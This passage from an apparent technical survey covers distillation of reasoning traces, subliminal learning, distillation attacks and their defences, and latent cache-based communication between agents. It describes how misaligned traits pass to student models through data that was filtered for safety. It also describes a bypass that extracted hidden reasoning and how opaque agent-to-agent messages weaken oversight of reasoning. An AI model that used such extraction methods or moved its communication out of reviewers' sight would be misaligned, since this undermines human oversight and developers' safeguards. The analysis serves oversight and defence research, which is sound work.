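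Checking has clearer benefits where the rules are explicit. The checker in the bin game sampled four possible actions and chose the first that fitted the game's rules, the earlier messages and what the agent could deduce from its known constraints. It raised success by about 10 to 40 percentage points across all models and settings. For the best communicating agents, it cut the share of steps that broke a placement rule from 28% to 14%. A similar checker could have caught E's mistake only if the system had stored D's condition, because the 14-day extension is consistent with everything E received.

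Recording a lesson's source lets a reviewer recover such a condition. ReasoningBank keeps the original run alongside the lessons but shows the agent only their titles and content. A reviewer could therefore find what D left out, but E would not know that anything was missing. AISAC records the author and time of each entry, which would also help someone who finds a bad entry to find others by the same agent. To avoid the error, E would have to read D's run before relying on the lesson, which would use up some of the time the memory was meant to save.

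## Training on another model's reasoning traces, and restricting access to them

A stored lesson helps an agent only when the system retrieves it and puts it in the context. Developers can also build reasoning into a model's weights by training it on traces. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce text that another model (the teacher) wrote.

Much distillation is uncontroversial. Developers distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation. Companies object when someone trains on their models' outputs without permission, which they call adversarial distillation. Preventing it is their main stated reason for hiding reasoning traces.

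### From traces to weights

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect traces by giving the teacher many problems with known answers.
2. Filter them, usually by discarding every trace that ends in a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the student, which means continuing its training on the traces that remain.
4. Test the student on new problems, alongside an untrained copy and a copy trained only on answers.

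The student normally learns from the teacher's written text rather than its token probabilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons: companies often don't release those probabilities, and models from different families split text into different tokens.

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce a quantity that *MI-Distillation* (2026) writes as

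loss(θ) = −Σ log *p*_θ(trace | problem)

with the sum running over all the problems. A trace's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every token counts. Suppose A's trace turns to the contract's definitions at a point where the student gave that move a 1% chance. Training changes the weights to make the move more likely. Where the student already expected the teacher's next word, the weights barely change.

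Small choices in how a student model is trained on reasoning traces can spoil the result. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's reasoning about how to summarise court opinions, without seeing the finished summaries. When then asked for a summary, the students often just wrote more reasoning. The researchers avoided this by putting the ordinary request for a summary in front of each training example.

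To test whether compressing reasoning traces before training helps a student model, developers also need to train students on traces that are simply cut short. *Compress-Distill* (2026) makes this comparison, keeping the final answer in both kinds of trace. If both groups of students did equally well, the benefit would come from brevity rather than from what the compression kept.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

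If a payment is equally likely to be late or on time, the right answer gives the student at most one bit of information. A trace of several hundred tokens gives it something to learn at each token, including why A did not count from the date of receipt. The trace also teaches the student to write down its working. A model trained only on questions and answers learns to answer immediately, so it must solve the whole problem in one pass through its layers.

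The Chinese company DeepSeek made this method famous in January 2025. It trained six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, which were mostly reasoning traces and came largely from its R1 model. The 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of problems from the 2024 AIME maths competition. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding correct answers.

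*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on material from three commercial models and tested it on school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH).

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
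| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The very large jump on GSM8K probably overstates how much mathematics the student learned. It scored below 1% before training, which suggests that it mostly failed to set out an answer at all, and training on traces would fix that quickly. On MATH, training on answers alone produced most of the gain, perhaps because such a small student couldn't follow the harder solutions. Students trained on summaries of the reasoning generally did better than those trained on answers and worse than those trained on full traces.

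A trace that states only a conclusion omits the reasoning, but a detailed one can be too hard for the student model to imitate. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) addresses this by starting with the student's own attempts that reached the right answer. Another model then rewrites them using the question and the supplied evidence.

Developers can also combine distillation with RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that RL alone beat distillation alone for almost every model tested on maths, and that distillation followed by RL beat both. The first finding seems to contradict DeepSeek's result. The teacher's size may explain the difference, since DeepSeek's teacher was far larger than its students, whereas Javaheri and colleagues mostly used one with 14 billion parameters.

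Distillation and RL work well together because RL can only reward successes that the student already produces at least occasionally. Distillation increased the number of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and RL can then make those successes frequent.

### Habits and errors that come along

Student models also learn the teacher's style of reasoning. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that they can copy long, unnecessary reasoning, which makes a small model slower and more expensive to run.

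Errors can also pass the filter, because it usually checks only the final answer. Suppose the buyer in the contract case paid on 10 April, and a trace wrongly counts the 30 days from 4 March, when the invoice arrived. The payment was late under either reading, so the trace ends in the right answer and passes the filter. A student trained on many such traces would learn the wrong rule. It would do well on a test made of similar cases but fail on payments that fall between the two deadlines. A test that included some of those payments would expose the error.

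Training data can even pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Subliminal learning

In all these cases, a careful reader could in principle find the problem in the traces. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a student model can also acquire a trait from data that doesn't mention it.

Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

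In a further experiment, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote reasoning traces for school maths problems. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and used another model to remove any that looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining traces still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often than students of ordinary teachers did.

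The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, apparently because they started from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, changing its own weights by Δ_S. Then

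Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

so the student's weights never move against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the subject of the outputs. If imitating the lists of numbers moves the student in the same direction at all, it can bring along part of the change that made the teacher prefer owls. With different starting weights, the same change would mean something else.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found the effect in a small Gemma 3 model too, and traced it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for developers who retrain all of a model's weights. But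 the owl experiment ran on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so the paper studies open-weight models instead.

This makes training on another agent's output riskier than reading it. Cloud and colleagues found that putting the numbers in a model's context, without training on them, didn't pass on the trait. B is therefore unlikely to pick up a hidden preference this way just by reading A's messages. A company that distils its own models faces more of this risk than a rival copying them, because its teacher and student are more likely to share a starting point.

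### Why developers hide traces

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July, people copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation with an OpenAI model into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days and stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to Moonshot but published no evidence of the link.

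Companies have a commercial interest in preventing others from training on their models' reasoning traces, but they also give a safety reason. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* argues that a copied model can inherit capabilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, applies this argument to exact reasoning traces in cybersecurity. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the supporting experiment, student models trained on exact traces of coding and defensive security work outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, even after a light round of RL.

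O'Shei also reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attacks had the same success rates, 16,000 prompts would yield about 8,600 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. Attackers may find methods that the tests didn't include.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. But a company can only count the harvesting it detects, so this figure is harder to interpret than the result of a test with a known number of attacks.

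Some of these defences cause problems for honest developers. OpenAI drops a model's later reasoning if someone edits an earlier message in the conversation. Anthropic's newest models return an error then, unless the developer agrees to have the reasoning removed. Agents have good reasons to edit earlier messages, and Anthropic expects problems to arise most often with software that summarises a long conversation to free up space. An agent that loses its reasoning this way can continue but may have to work some things out again.

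### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, compared three companies' documentation as of May 2026. According to the survey, Anthropic returns raw reasoning to developers who ask for it, OpenAI returns only summaries, and Google shows full reasoning in its own console but returns only a cryptographic signature through the API that other software uses.

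Ansari's description of Anthropic doesn't match the company's current documentation. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. On newer models, developers get no readable reasoning unless they request a summary, which a separate model writes. They pay for the full reasoning either way. Some models may refuse if asked to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Ansari seems to have treated "enabled", a setting that turns reasoning on, as one that displays it in full. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did return its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon. For Claude 4 models, those customers had to contact their account team to get it.

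The survey's account of Google is doubtful too. Javaheri and colleagues list Gemini with GPT and Claude as models that return summaries of their reasoning, and they used summaries from a Gemini model in their experiments. The three companies' policies now look much more alike than the survey suggests, at least for API access.

Ansari counts either raw or summarised reasoning as enough to make monitoring of reasoning "currently deployable". If a law only required companies to expose their models' reasoning, a company could therefore comply by providing a summary from its own summariser. Ansari does, however, treat access to a trace and its accuracy as separate questions.

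### Whether summaries prevent copying

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a model can be copied without access to its hidden traces. They had a weak model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write full traces from the teacher's summaries and final answers. They then trained a student on these reconstructions and continued with RL. They first used an open-weight teacher so that they could compare the results with training on its real traces. After RL, the student did about as well with the reconstructions as with the originals. They obtained similar improvements using summaries from GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3.6.

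OpenAI's experiment suggests the opposite, since its students did better with exact traces even after some RL. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI's students apparently trained on the summaries themselves, with no model expanding them first, and had only light RL. The tasks were also different. In the comparison with real traces, Javaheri and colleagues used summaries that described every step and gave the key results, which helps much more than a high-level summary. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters and worked on maths problems with checkable answers. How much summaries protect a frontier model's skill at long security tasks is therefore uncertain, but a company that relies on summaries should test them against a copier who reconstructs the traces and then uses RL.

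Another defence is to alter the teacher's text so that students learn less from it. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, at settings that cut the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. Students trained on this text were worse at first, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. The method also gives paying customers somewhat less accurate answers, and text altered to mislead a student would be a poor record for a reviewer.

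As the reconstructed traces show, a copier only needs steps that lead to the right answer, whether or not the teacher took them, but a reviewer needs to know what the model actually wrote. In the contract case, a weak model could expand "the payment was late, counting from the invoice date" into a tidy page of reasoning that would train a student well. The page wouldn't mention the missing amendment, because the weak model had no information about it. A summary can therefore leave out what a reviewer most needs and still give a copier much of what it wants.

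### Who could be allowed to read the full trace

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to find out what went wrong in complicated automated work. He concedes that a trace may be unreliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also calls preserving its ability to monitor traces a core goal of its research. At present, then, people can oversee raw traces, but mostly only if they work for the company that built the model.

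There is also a safety argument for keeping traces from the public. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it argued that monitoring a model's reasoning is useful only if the company doesn't train that reasoning to please users. Companies that displayed every trace would be under pressure to train it that way. This argument doesn't apply to sharing traces with a few outside experts who understand that they can look strange.

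| Who reads what | Copying | Debugging | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads full traces | Easiest | Best, because customers can look for the step that went wrong | Any outsider can check the runs they have |
| Customers read summaries | Harder, but perhaps only slightly for a copier who uses RL | Often enough, unless the summary omits the problem | Outsiders depend on the company's summariser |
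| Vetted evaluators read full traces | Little extra risk if they can't take away large numbers | No direct help to customers | Good for the runs they see, and everyone else depends on their reports |

Letting vetted evaluators read full traces looks like the best choice for oversight, provided that the company doesn't choose which runs they see or decide what they may publish. This does little for a customer whose agent has just deleted the wrong file, but the company could offer such customers summaries, plus the full traces of a few runs on request. The arrangement for Claude 4 on Amazon shows that a company can give selected customers fuller access. Investigating a failure may take only one trace, whereas copying a model takes thousands, so a limit on the number of traces would hinder copiers much more than customers. The limit would need identity checks, because someone with 24,000 fraudulent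 accounts could ask for a few traces from each. Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

None of these arrangements would by itself give the trace to an agent at another company. If A works for the supplier and B for the buyer, B usually receives only A's message. A's operator could send the encrypted reasoning too, but with several of Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created the reasoning or a linked account can use it. The service would drop the reasoning without returning an error, and B would answer as if A had sent only the message.

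## Choosing between text and internal states for communication

A developer who runs both agents on open-weight models can copy some of the numbers that A's model computed while reading the contract straight into B's model, without having A write anything. Commercial services mostly rule this out. Such latent communication could save the time A spends writing, and it might preserve doubts that A would have left out of a message. But people can't read it, and it works only between models whose internal states are compatible.

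### Three kinds of internal state

Methods differ mainly in where they take the numbers from. CIPHER takes them from the model's vocabulary. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that enters the bottom layer in place of the word. As *Beyond tokens* explains, CIPHER doesn't pick one token but averages the embeddings of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

message vector = Σ *p*(token) × embedding(token)

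It places this vector in the receiver's prompt, where a word's embedding would normally go, and repeats the process for each position in the message. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and "late" is (1, 0) and "disputed" is (0, 1). If A's model gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, B gets (0.7, 0.3), whereas a written message would contain only one of the words.

Averaging token embeddings by their probabilities loses some information about the alternatives. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so different sets of probabilities can produce the same average. The probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may split its probability between "late" and "overdue", even though both words mean the same thing about the payment.

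Interlat collects hidden states from the sender's last layer, and a small trained component converts them so they can enter the receiver's bottom layer alongside its prompt. *Beyond tokens* describes Interlat as sending only the state for the final token, but *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sending a whole sequence of states, which could carry much more. With compression, Interlat ran up to 24 times as fast as agents that exchanged text.

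Passing on the KV cache gives the receiver the most to draw on. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built LatentMAS, in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all run on the same model and only the solver writes anything:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. The system takes the last layer's hidden state and feeds it into the bottom layer as the next input, without choosing a token. It repeats this for up to 80 steps.
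3. It copies the keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the critic's own cache, layer by layer.
4. The critic reads its instructions, drawing on the planner's cache as if it had done that processing itself, and adds its own unwritten steps. The refiner then does the same.
5. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer.

A hidden state from the top of the model has a different form from an embedding at the bottom, so step 2 also needs a conversion:

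next input = *h* *W*ₐ, where *W*ₐ ≈ *W*ₒᵤₜ⁺ *W*ᵢₙ

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W*ᵢₙ holds the input embeddings, *W*ₒᵤₜ turns a hidden state into a score for each token, and *W*ₒᵤₜ⁺ approximately reverses that. LatentMAS calculates *W*ₐ once from the model's weights, so it needs no training. The conversion raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tasks. Each unwritten step adds a full pass to the system's opaque serial depth.

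Zou and colleagues prove that a receiver produces the same output from this cache as it would if given the earlier agents' outputs directly. The transfer therefore loses nothing, but the proof doesn't show that the receiver uses the cache well.

### When the models differ

LatentMAS can copy caches because its agents share a model. Another model may split text into different tokens, have a different number of layers, and represent the same information with different patterns of numbers. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, developed a method, C2C, that deals with each of these:

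- **Tokens.** The software turns each of the receiver's tokens back into text and splits that text the way the sender's model would. If this gives several tokens, it uses the one that covers the most text.
- **Layers.** It pairs the two models' last layers, then the layers before those, and so on until the shallower model runs out.
- **Numbers.** A trained network, the fuser, combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's own cache. A gate for each layer can switch the addition off.

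Both models stay unchanged while the fuser learns from 500,000 examples. The receiver still needs its own cache. Replacing it with a converted version of the sender's cache gave an average accuracy of 20.7% on four multiple-choice tests, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy was 44.9% when the fuser added to the receiver's cache instead, and 48.0% when the gates were also used.

Training a fuser for every pair takes a lot of compute. For one pair of small models, the trained part had 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiver's 596 million. Ten models that all communicate with one another form 90 sender–receiver pairs. *Beyond tokens* describes an alternative, Vision Wormhole, which converts every model's states to and from one shared format, so the number of converters grows in proportion to the number of models. It delivers the message through the part of the receiver that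 normally processes images.

Two caches of the same size can still be incompatible. Further training can change what the numbers in a cache represent. A cache also encodes each token's position, which may be wrong when the cache is placed before a different text.

### The case for leaving text

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that language was made for people and suits models badly. Many different internal states can lead to the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the sender's state from the words. If *f* turns a state *h* into text, and *f*⁻¹ is the receiver's best attempt to reverse this, the error is

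δ = ‖*h* − *f*⁻¹(*f*(*h*))‖

They expect such errors to add up over many rounds until the agents are no longer working to the same plan. This argument is theoretical and assumes that good communication means reproducing the sender's state. To decide about the payment, B needs only the dates, the clause and the doubt about the amendment, which A could write in two sentences. Agents can also ask each other questions, which may correct errors before they add up.

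*Beyond tokens* makes the narrower and more defensible point that when the software picks one token, it discards the alternatives and their probabilities. A can put a doubt into words only if its model treats the doubt as worth mentioning, which it didn't in the contract case.

The other argument is that text takes extra computation and time, because A has to generate a message and B has to process it again. *Beyond tokens* estimates that writing and rereading take about the same amount of arithmetic. Writing takes much longer, though, because a model writes tokens one by one but can read them all at once. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an average of 80 tokens, and the receiver took 32 milliseconds to read its entire input. With C2C, combining the caches took 90 milliseconds, and the total time fell from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds.

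Sending the numbers takes time too. *Beyond tokens* gives a rule for when it pays:

time saved > setup + (size ÷ bandwidth) + alignment + injection

where injection means inserting the numbers into the receiver. Caches are large. In tests of a model with 4 billion parameters, Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026), in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured about 144 MiB for a cache covering roughly 1,000 tokens. Sending that much over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 1.2 seconds, which would use up nearly all the time that Fu and colleagues' sender spent writing. At 100 gigabits per second it takes about 12 milliseconds, and agents on the same chip may not need to copy anything. Latent communication therefore makes most sense inside one data centre, with long contexts or long messages.

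### Reported gains and what they compare

LatentMAS was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single agent. It was 2.8% more accurate than the same four agents exchanging written reasoning, and 4.6% more accurate than text agents in a second arrangement, where three specialists report to a summariser. It also generated 71% fewer tokens than text agents in the first arrangement and 84% fewer in the second, and ran about four times as fast in both. The accuracy gains seem to be relative rather than in percentage points, because in the paper's main tables the four-agent system beats text by an average of only about 1.5 points. Each year's AIME test has 30 problems, so several reported gains of 3.3 or 3.4 points amount to solving one more problem.

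The comparison also depends heavily on how well the text agents perform. With Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME problems, Zou and colleagues' text agents scored 53.3% and LatentMAS scored 56.7%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on the same problems, the text agents scored 76.6% and LatentMAS scored 46.6%. Text agents did better in 18 of their 21 combinations of model and benchmark, and tied in two. The evidence that LatentMAS is more accurate is therefore weak, though it was usually faster in both studies.

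C2C beat text by an average of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the sender, and was 1.5 to 14 times as fast. In the text version, the sender wrote an analysis and the receiver read it along with the question. The receiver had only 0.6 billion parameters and could write at most 64 tokens, so these tests are weak evidence about agents that reason at length.

Much of C2C's gain also came from something other than a second model's knowledge. The receiver averaged 37.0% alone and 48.0% with C2C, but it still averaged 46.4% when the sender was another copy of the receiver's own model. Evidently, a fuser trained on 500,000 examples helps a small model even when the sender has no extra knowledge, and the text agents had no such training.

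### Replacing the message

A gain like this doesn't show that the receiver used anything the sender worked out, because the extra numbers could help just by giving the receiver more to compute with. Two audits tested this by swapping the cache just before it reached the receiver, much as testers can swap a written trace for one from another problem.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, July 2026) tested LatentMAS with two Qwen3 models on school maths (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-C) and competition maths (MATH-500). The receiver got the real message, no message, a message from another problem, or a message it had produced itself with the same amount of computation. The table shows differences in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

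| Benchmark and model size | Real message compared with none | Another problem's message compared with none | Real message compared with another problem's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| ARC-C, 4 billion | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| ARC-C, 8 billion | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| MATH-500, 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

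On MATH-500, messages about the wrong problem produced more than half of the smaller model's gain and about four fifths of the larger model's. On GSM8K, the smaller model's overall change of −1.0 is the net result of two larger effects. Receiving any cache hurt its performance, but the right content recovered most of the loss.

Comparing the sender's message with one the receiver produced itself tests whether a separate agent is needed. For the smaller model on GSM8K, the sender's message did 2 points worse than the receiver's own, though the difference could be chance. For the larger model on MATH-500, the sender's message did 10 points better. But it also beat no message by 10 points, so the receiver's own message must have added nothing, while messages about unrelated problems added 8 points. This result is strange and, with only 40 problems, may be mostly noise. The other tests used 40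 to 100 problems each, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

In August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath published a larger audit, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* They separated tasks in which the receiver needs the sender's information from tasks the receiver can do alone. For the first kind, they gave the sender four facts, each linking an invented name to an invented "signal word". The receiver saw one signal word and had to choose the matching name from the four.

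With the real cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a similar list that didn't contain the answer, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing would give. With a cache from another question, it got only 11% right, because about 64% of its answers matched the other question. The receiver was clearly using the facts in the cache, even when they led to wrong answers. Four other models from three families gave similar results, although Mistral-Nemo reached only 84% to 86% with the real cache. Putting the facts into ordinary paragraphs made no difference.

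On standard benchmarks, by contrast, the receiver has the whole question, and swapping the real cache for one from another problem made little difference. Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on GSM8K with either cache. On medical exam questions, it scored 75.2% with the real cache and 74.8% with the wrong one. Setting every number in the cache to zero lowered the medical score by 14.7 points, so someone who compared the real cache only with a zeroed one would have concluded that the content was important. Filling the cache with random numbers reduced accuracy to almost zero on every benchmark.

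The researchers planned in advance to test whether the content was worth less than 2.8 points, the gain that LatentMAS reported over text. All seven tests with Qwen3 models passed, though one found a small benefit of 1.5 points. The 2.8 in the original paper seems to be a relative figure, so this limit is looser than it looks. The 90% confidence intervals are more informative. Their upper ends were below one point for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on GSM8K and ARC-C, and in two tests with Mistral-Nemo. The Mistral-Nemo tests narrowly missed the researchers' formal standard, but only because the real cache might have been almost 2.8 points worse than the wrong one.

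Cheng and colleagues also used the invented-facts task to test C2C and KVComm, which passes on caches from selected layers. The receiver was Qwen3-8B each time.

| System | Real cache | Another question's cache | Facts written in the receiver's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 100% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 100% |

C2C may have failed because both models always read the same prompt during training. C2C learned to add the sender's interpretation of a shared text, and it may never have learned to deliver facts that the receiver hasn't seen. The column for written facts shows that the receiver could do the task, but not how well a sender would have summarised the facts in a message.

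In the contract case, B has read neither the contract nor the payment records, so A's cache could be very useful. But most published gains come from tests in which every agent reads the same question, and in those tests the audits detected little or no consistent contribution from the sender's content. A developer judging a new method should look for a test that gives the receiver a message from the wrong example, and for a task that the receiver can't do without help.

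### Sending less, and sending other kinds of state

Three methods from October 2026 try to make latent communication more efficient or extend it to newer models. KITE, by Zhang and colleagues, sends the cache from a single layer. To choose the layer, they run the receiver with the full cache and record its hidden states, then repeat the run with one layer's cache at a time, feeding in the same tokens. They then pick the layer whose hidden states come closest to those from the full-cache run, and use it for every later task. KITE sends 28 to 36 times less data than LatentMAS and scored higher in every combination they tested, by as much as 23.3 points, or seven AIME problems.

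KITE did better than text in 10 of 21 combinations, six of them with the weakest model. With Qwen3-8B, it was less accurate and slower than text on both AIME tests. The paper counts KITE's messages as smaller than text in most cases, but only because it treats each written word as a full embedding of thousands of numbers, when a system can send the word itself in a few bytes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that sending one layer filters out distracting information. Alternatively, inserting a cache may disturb the receiver, and a smaller cache may disturb it less. They didn't test a receiver given no message or a message from a different problem, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

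SelectKV, by Liao and colleagues, keeps every layer but drops a tenth of the newly added token positions. It favours positions that resemble the sender's final state and positions that differ from their neighbours. On 100 problems from each of six benchmarks, it cut the data by almost 10%. Accuracy stayed the same on two benchmarks, fell by one point on three and by six on a programming test. The choice of positions matters. With the same number of positions kept, accuracy on medical questions was 62% with SelectKV, 56% with random positions and 11% with only the most recent ones.

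Their other method, HyLaMAS, handles models that keep only part of their memory in a KV cache. Many layers in Qwen3.5 keep a running state of fixed size instead, so HyLaMAS passes on both the cache and the running state. Compared with agents that exchange text, it generated 53% to 80% fewer tokens and was 1.2 to 2.8 times as fast.

With the largest model, a single agent did about as well as a team, so these tasks didn't need one. The single agent averaged 91.2% across the six benchmarks and took 96 minutes in total. Text agents averaged 90.5% in 212 minutes, and HyLaMAS averaged 90.5% in 130 minutes, so its main benefit was making the team faster. HyLaMAS improved the smallest model's accuracy, which averaged 70.8% with it and 68.2% alone. In a separate test on medical questions, accuracy was 88% when the agents passed on all their state and 90% when they passed on nothing, a difference that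 could easily be chance.

### What text makes possible

Any language model can read a written message, so a shared file of notes still works after a developer upgrades the models, but the new model may be unable to use stored caches. Text is also easy to correct. If a person learns that an amendment extends the payment period to 45 days, they can change one sentence in A's notes. Nobody knows how to make the same correction in a cache's millions of keys and values, so the developer would have to run A again.

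People can also check text for mistakes and tampering. *Beyond tokens* cites experiments in which checks on the visible text missed changes to the accompanying cache. Cryptographic signatures can detect changes made in transit, but not a sender that was wrong or malicious from the start. The survey recommends that agents from different organisations treat the states they receive from each other as untrusted data.

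Anyone who runs the right model could probably extract confidential details from a cache. In the August audit, a receiver recovered invented names and signal words from a cache with perfect accuracy. This gives reason to doubt Fu and colleagues' suggestion that sending caches could improve privacy because the content isn't in readable form.

LatentMAS has a debugging mode that turns its unwritten steps into text. This could help a developer find an obvious error, but the text can omit parts of those steps, and the receiving agent uses the original internal state rather than the text. The survey proposes sending a short written message with the state and binding the two cryptographically. A signature would prove that the message and state belong together, but someone would still have to test whether the message matches what the state contains.

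### Whether developers will keep using text

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post written at the research group Aether, covers a related question: whether models will stop reasoning in text. "Neuralese" is its term for long chains of reasoning in internal states. It gives six reasons to expect the change:

- Text loses information.
- Companies spend a growing share of computing power on the later stages of training, where models that reason in internal states are at less of a disadvantage.
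- Many researchers are working on such models.
- Some people report thinking without words.
- Training may more easily build long reasoning into a model's weights than teach it to write useful steps.
- A model that can reason in internal states can do everything a model with a written trace can do, and more.

Its seven reasons to expect text to last are:

- Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and nothing comparable exists for internal states.
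- Developers can train ordinary transformers on all the tokens of a text at once, which is much harder if each step depends on the last hidden state.
- Developers and customers use readable traces to fix problems.
- Most people rely on words to think, perhaps because separate words make errors easier to correct.
- Decades of attempts haven't produced a model of this kind that works at scale.
- Deeper computation takes longer, so a training run of fixed length can use less data.
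- Readable traces help with safety.

The post reaches no firm conclusion, but doubts that companies would keep readable traces for safety alone if neuralese proved much more capable.

These arguments concern one model's reasoning, and some of them are weaker for messages between agents. The training problems are much less of an obstacle, since LatentMAS and KITE run on ordinary transformers with no further training. Developers could therefore adopt latent messages well before anyone builds a leading model that reasons in internal states. Commercial demand for readable text is also weaker, because customers often don't see the messages between subagents.

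The argument about error correction may be stronger for messages. If A writes "31 March", the tenth agent in a chain can receive exactly the same date as the second. Small errors in converted or compressed states could build up along the chain without anyone noticing.

### Working with other companies' models

The list of thirteen omits another argument for text, which is that agents from different companies need a common language. If A works for the supplier and B for the buyer, their models may differ in every respect that C2C has to align, and new versions would keep breaking the connection. Model designs are also becoming more varied, as the running states in Qwen3.5 show. Latent communication also requires access to a model's internal states, and companies that hide reasoning traces to prevent copying have little reason to give a rival even more detailed information. Agents from different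 companies will probably still normally communicate in text, unless the companies agree on a shared format and accept the risks.

The need to work with other companies' agents gives a company a reason to keep the messages it sends them readable, but little reason to do the same for its internal messages. Agents built on the same model are the easiest to connect through internal states, and a lead agent and its subagents often share a model. A supplier could run twenty agents on one model, let them exchange caches, and have one of them write "the payment was late" to the buyer. Both companies could read that sentence but not the exchanges that led to it.

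A customer who combines models from several vendors in one product would still need them to communicate in text. How much this protects oversight depends on how common such mixed teams become relative to teams that a single vendor supplies and runs.

### Making the choice

Before choosing a medium, a developer should check whether one agent can do the job alone, since it often can when every agent would read the same material. If the receiver needs something from the sender, the choice between text and internal states depends mainly on whether the models match, how much time writing takes, and who needs to check the result.

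| Models | Cost of writing and rereading | Stakes and need for review | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Low | Any | Text, because there is little time to save |
| From different companies | Any | Any | Text, with the facts and doubts that the receiver needs |
| Different, but the developer can access both | High, and the same pair will run many times | Low | Text at first; a trained fuser if it beats good text agents and passes a test with mismatched messages |
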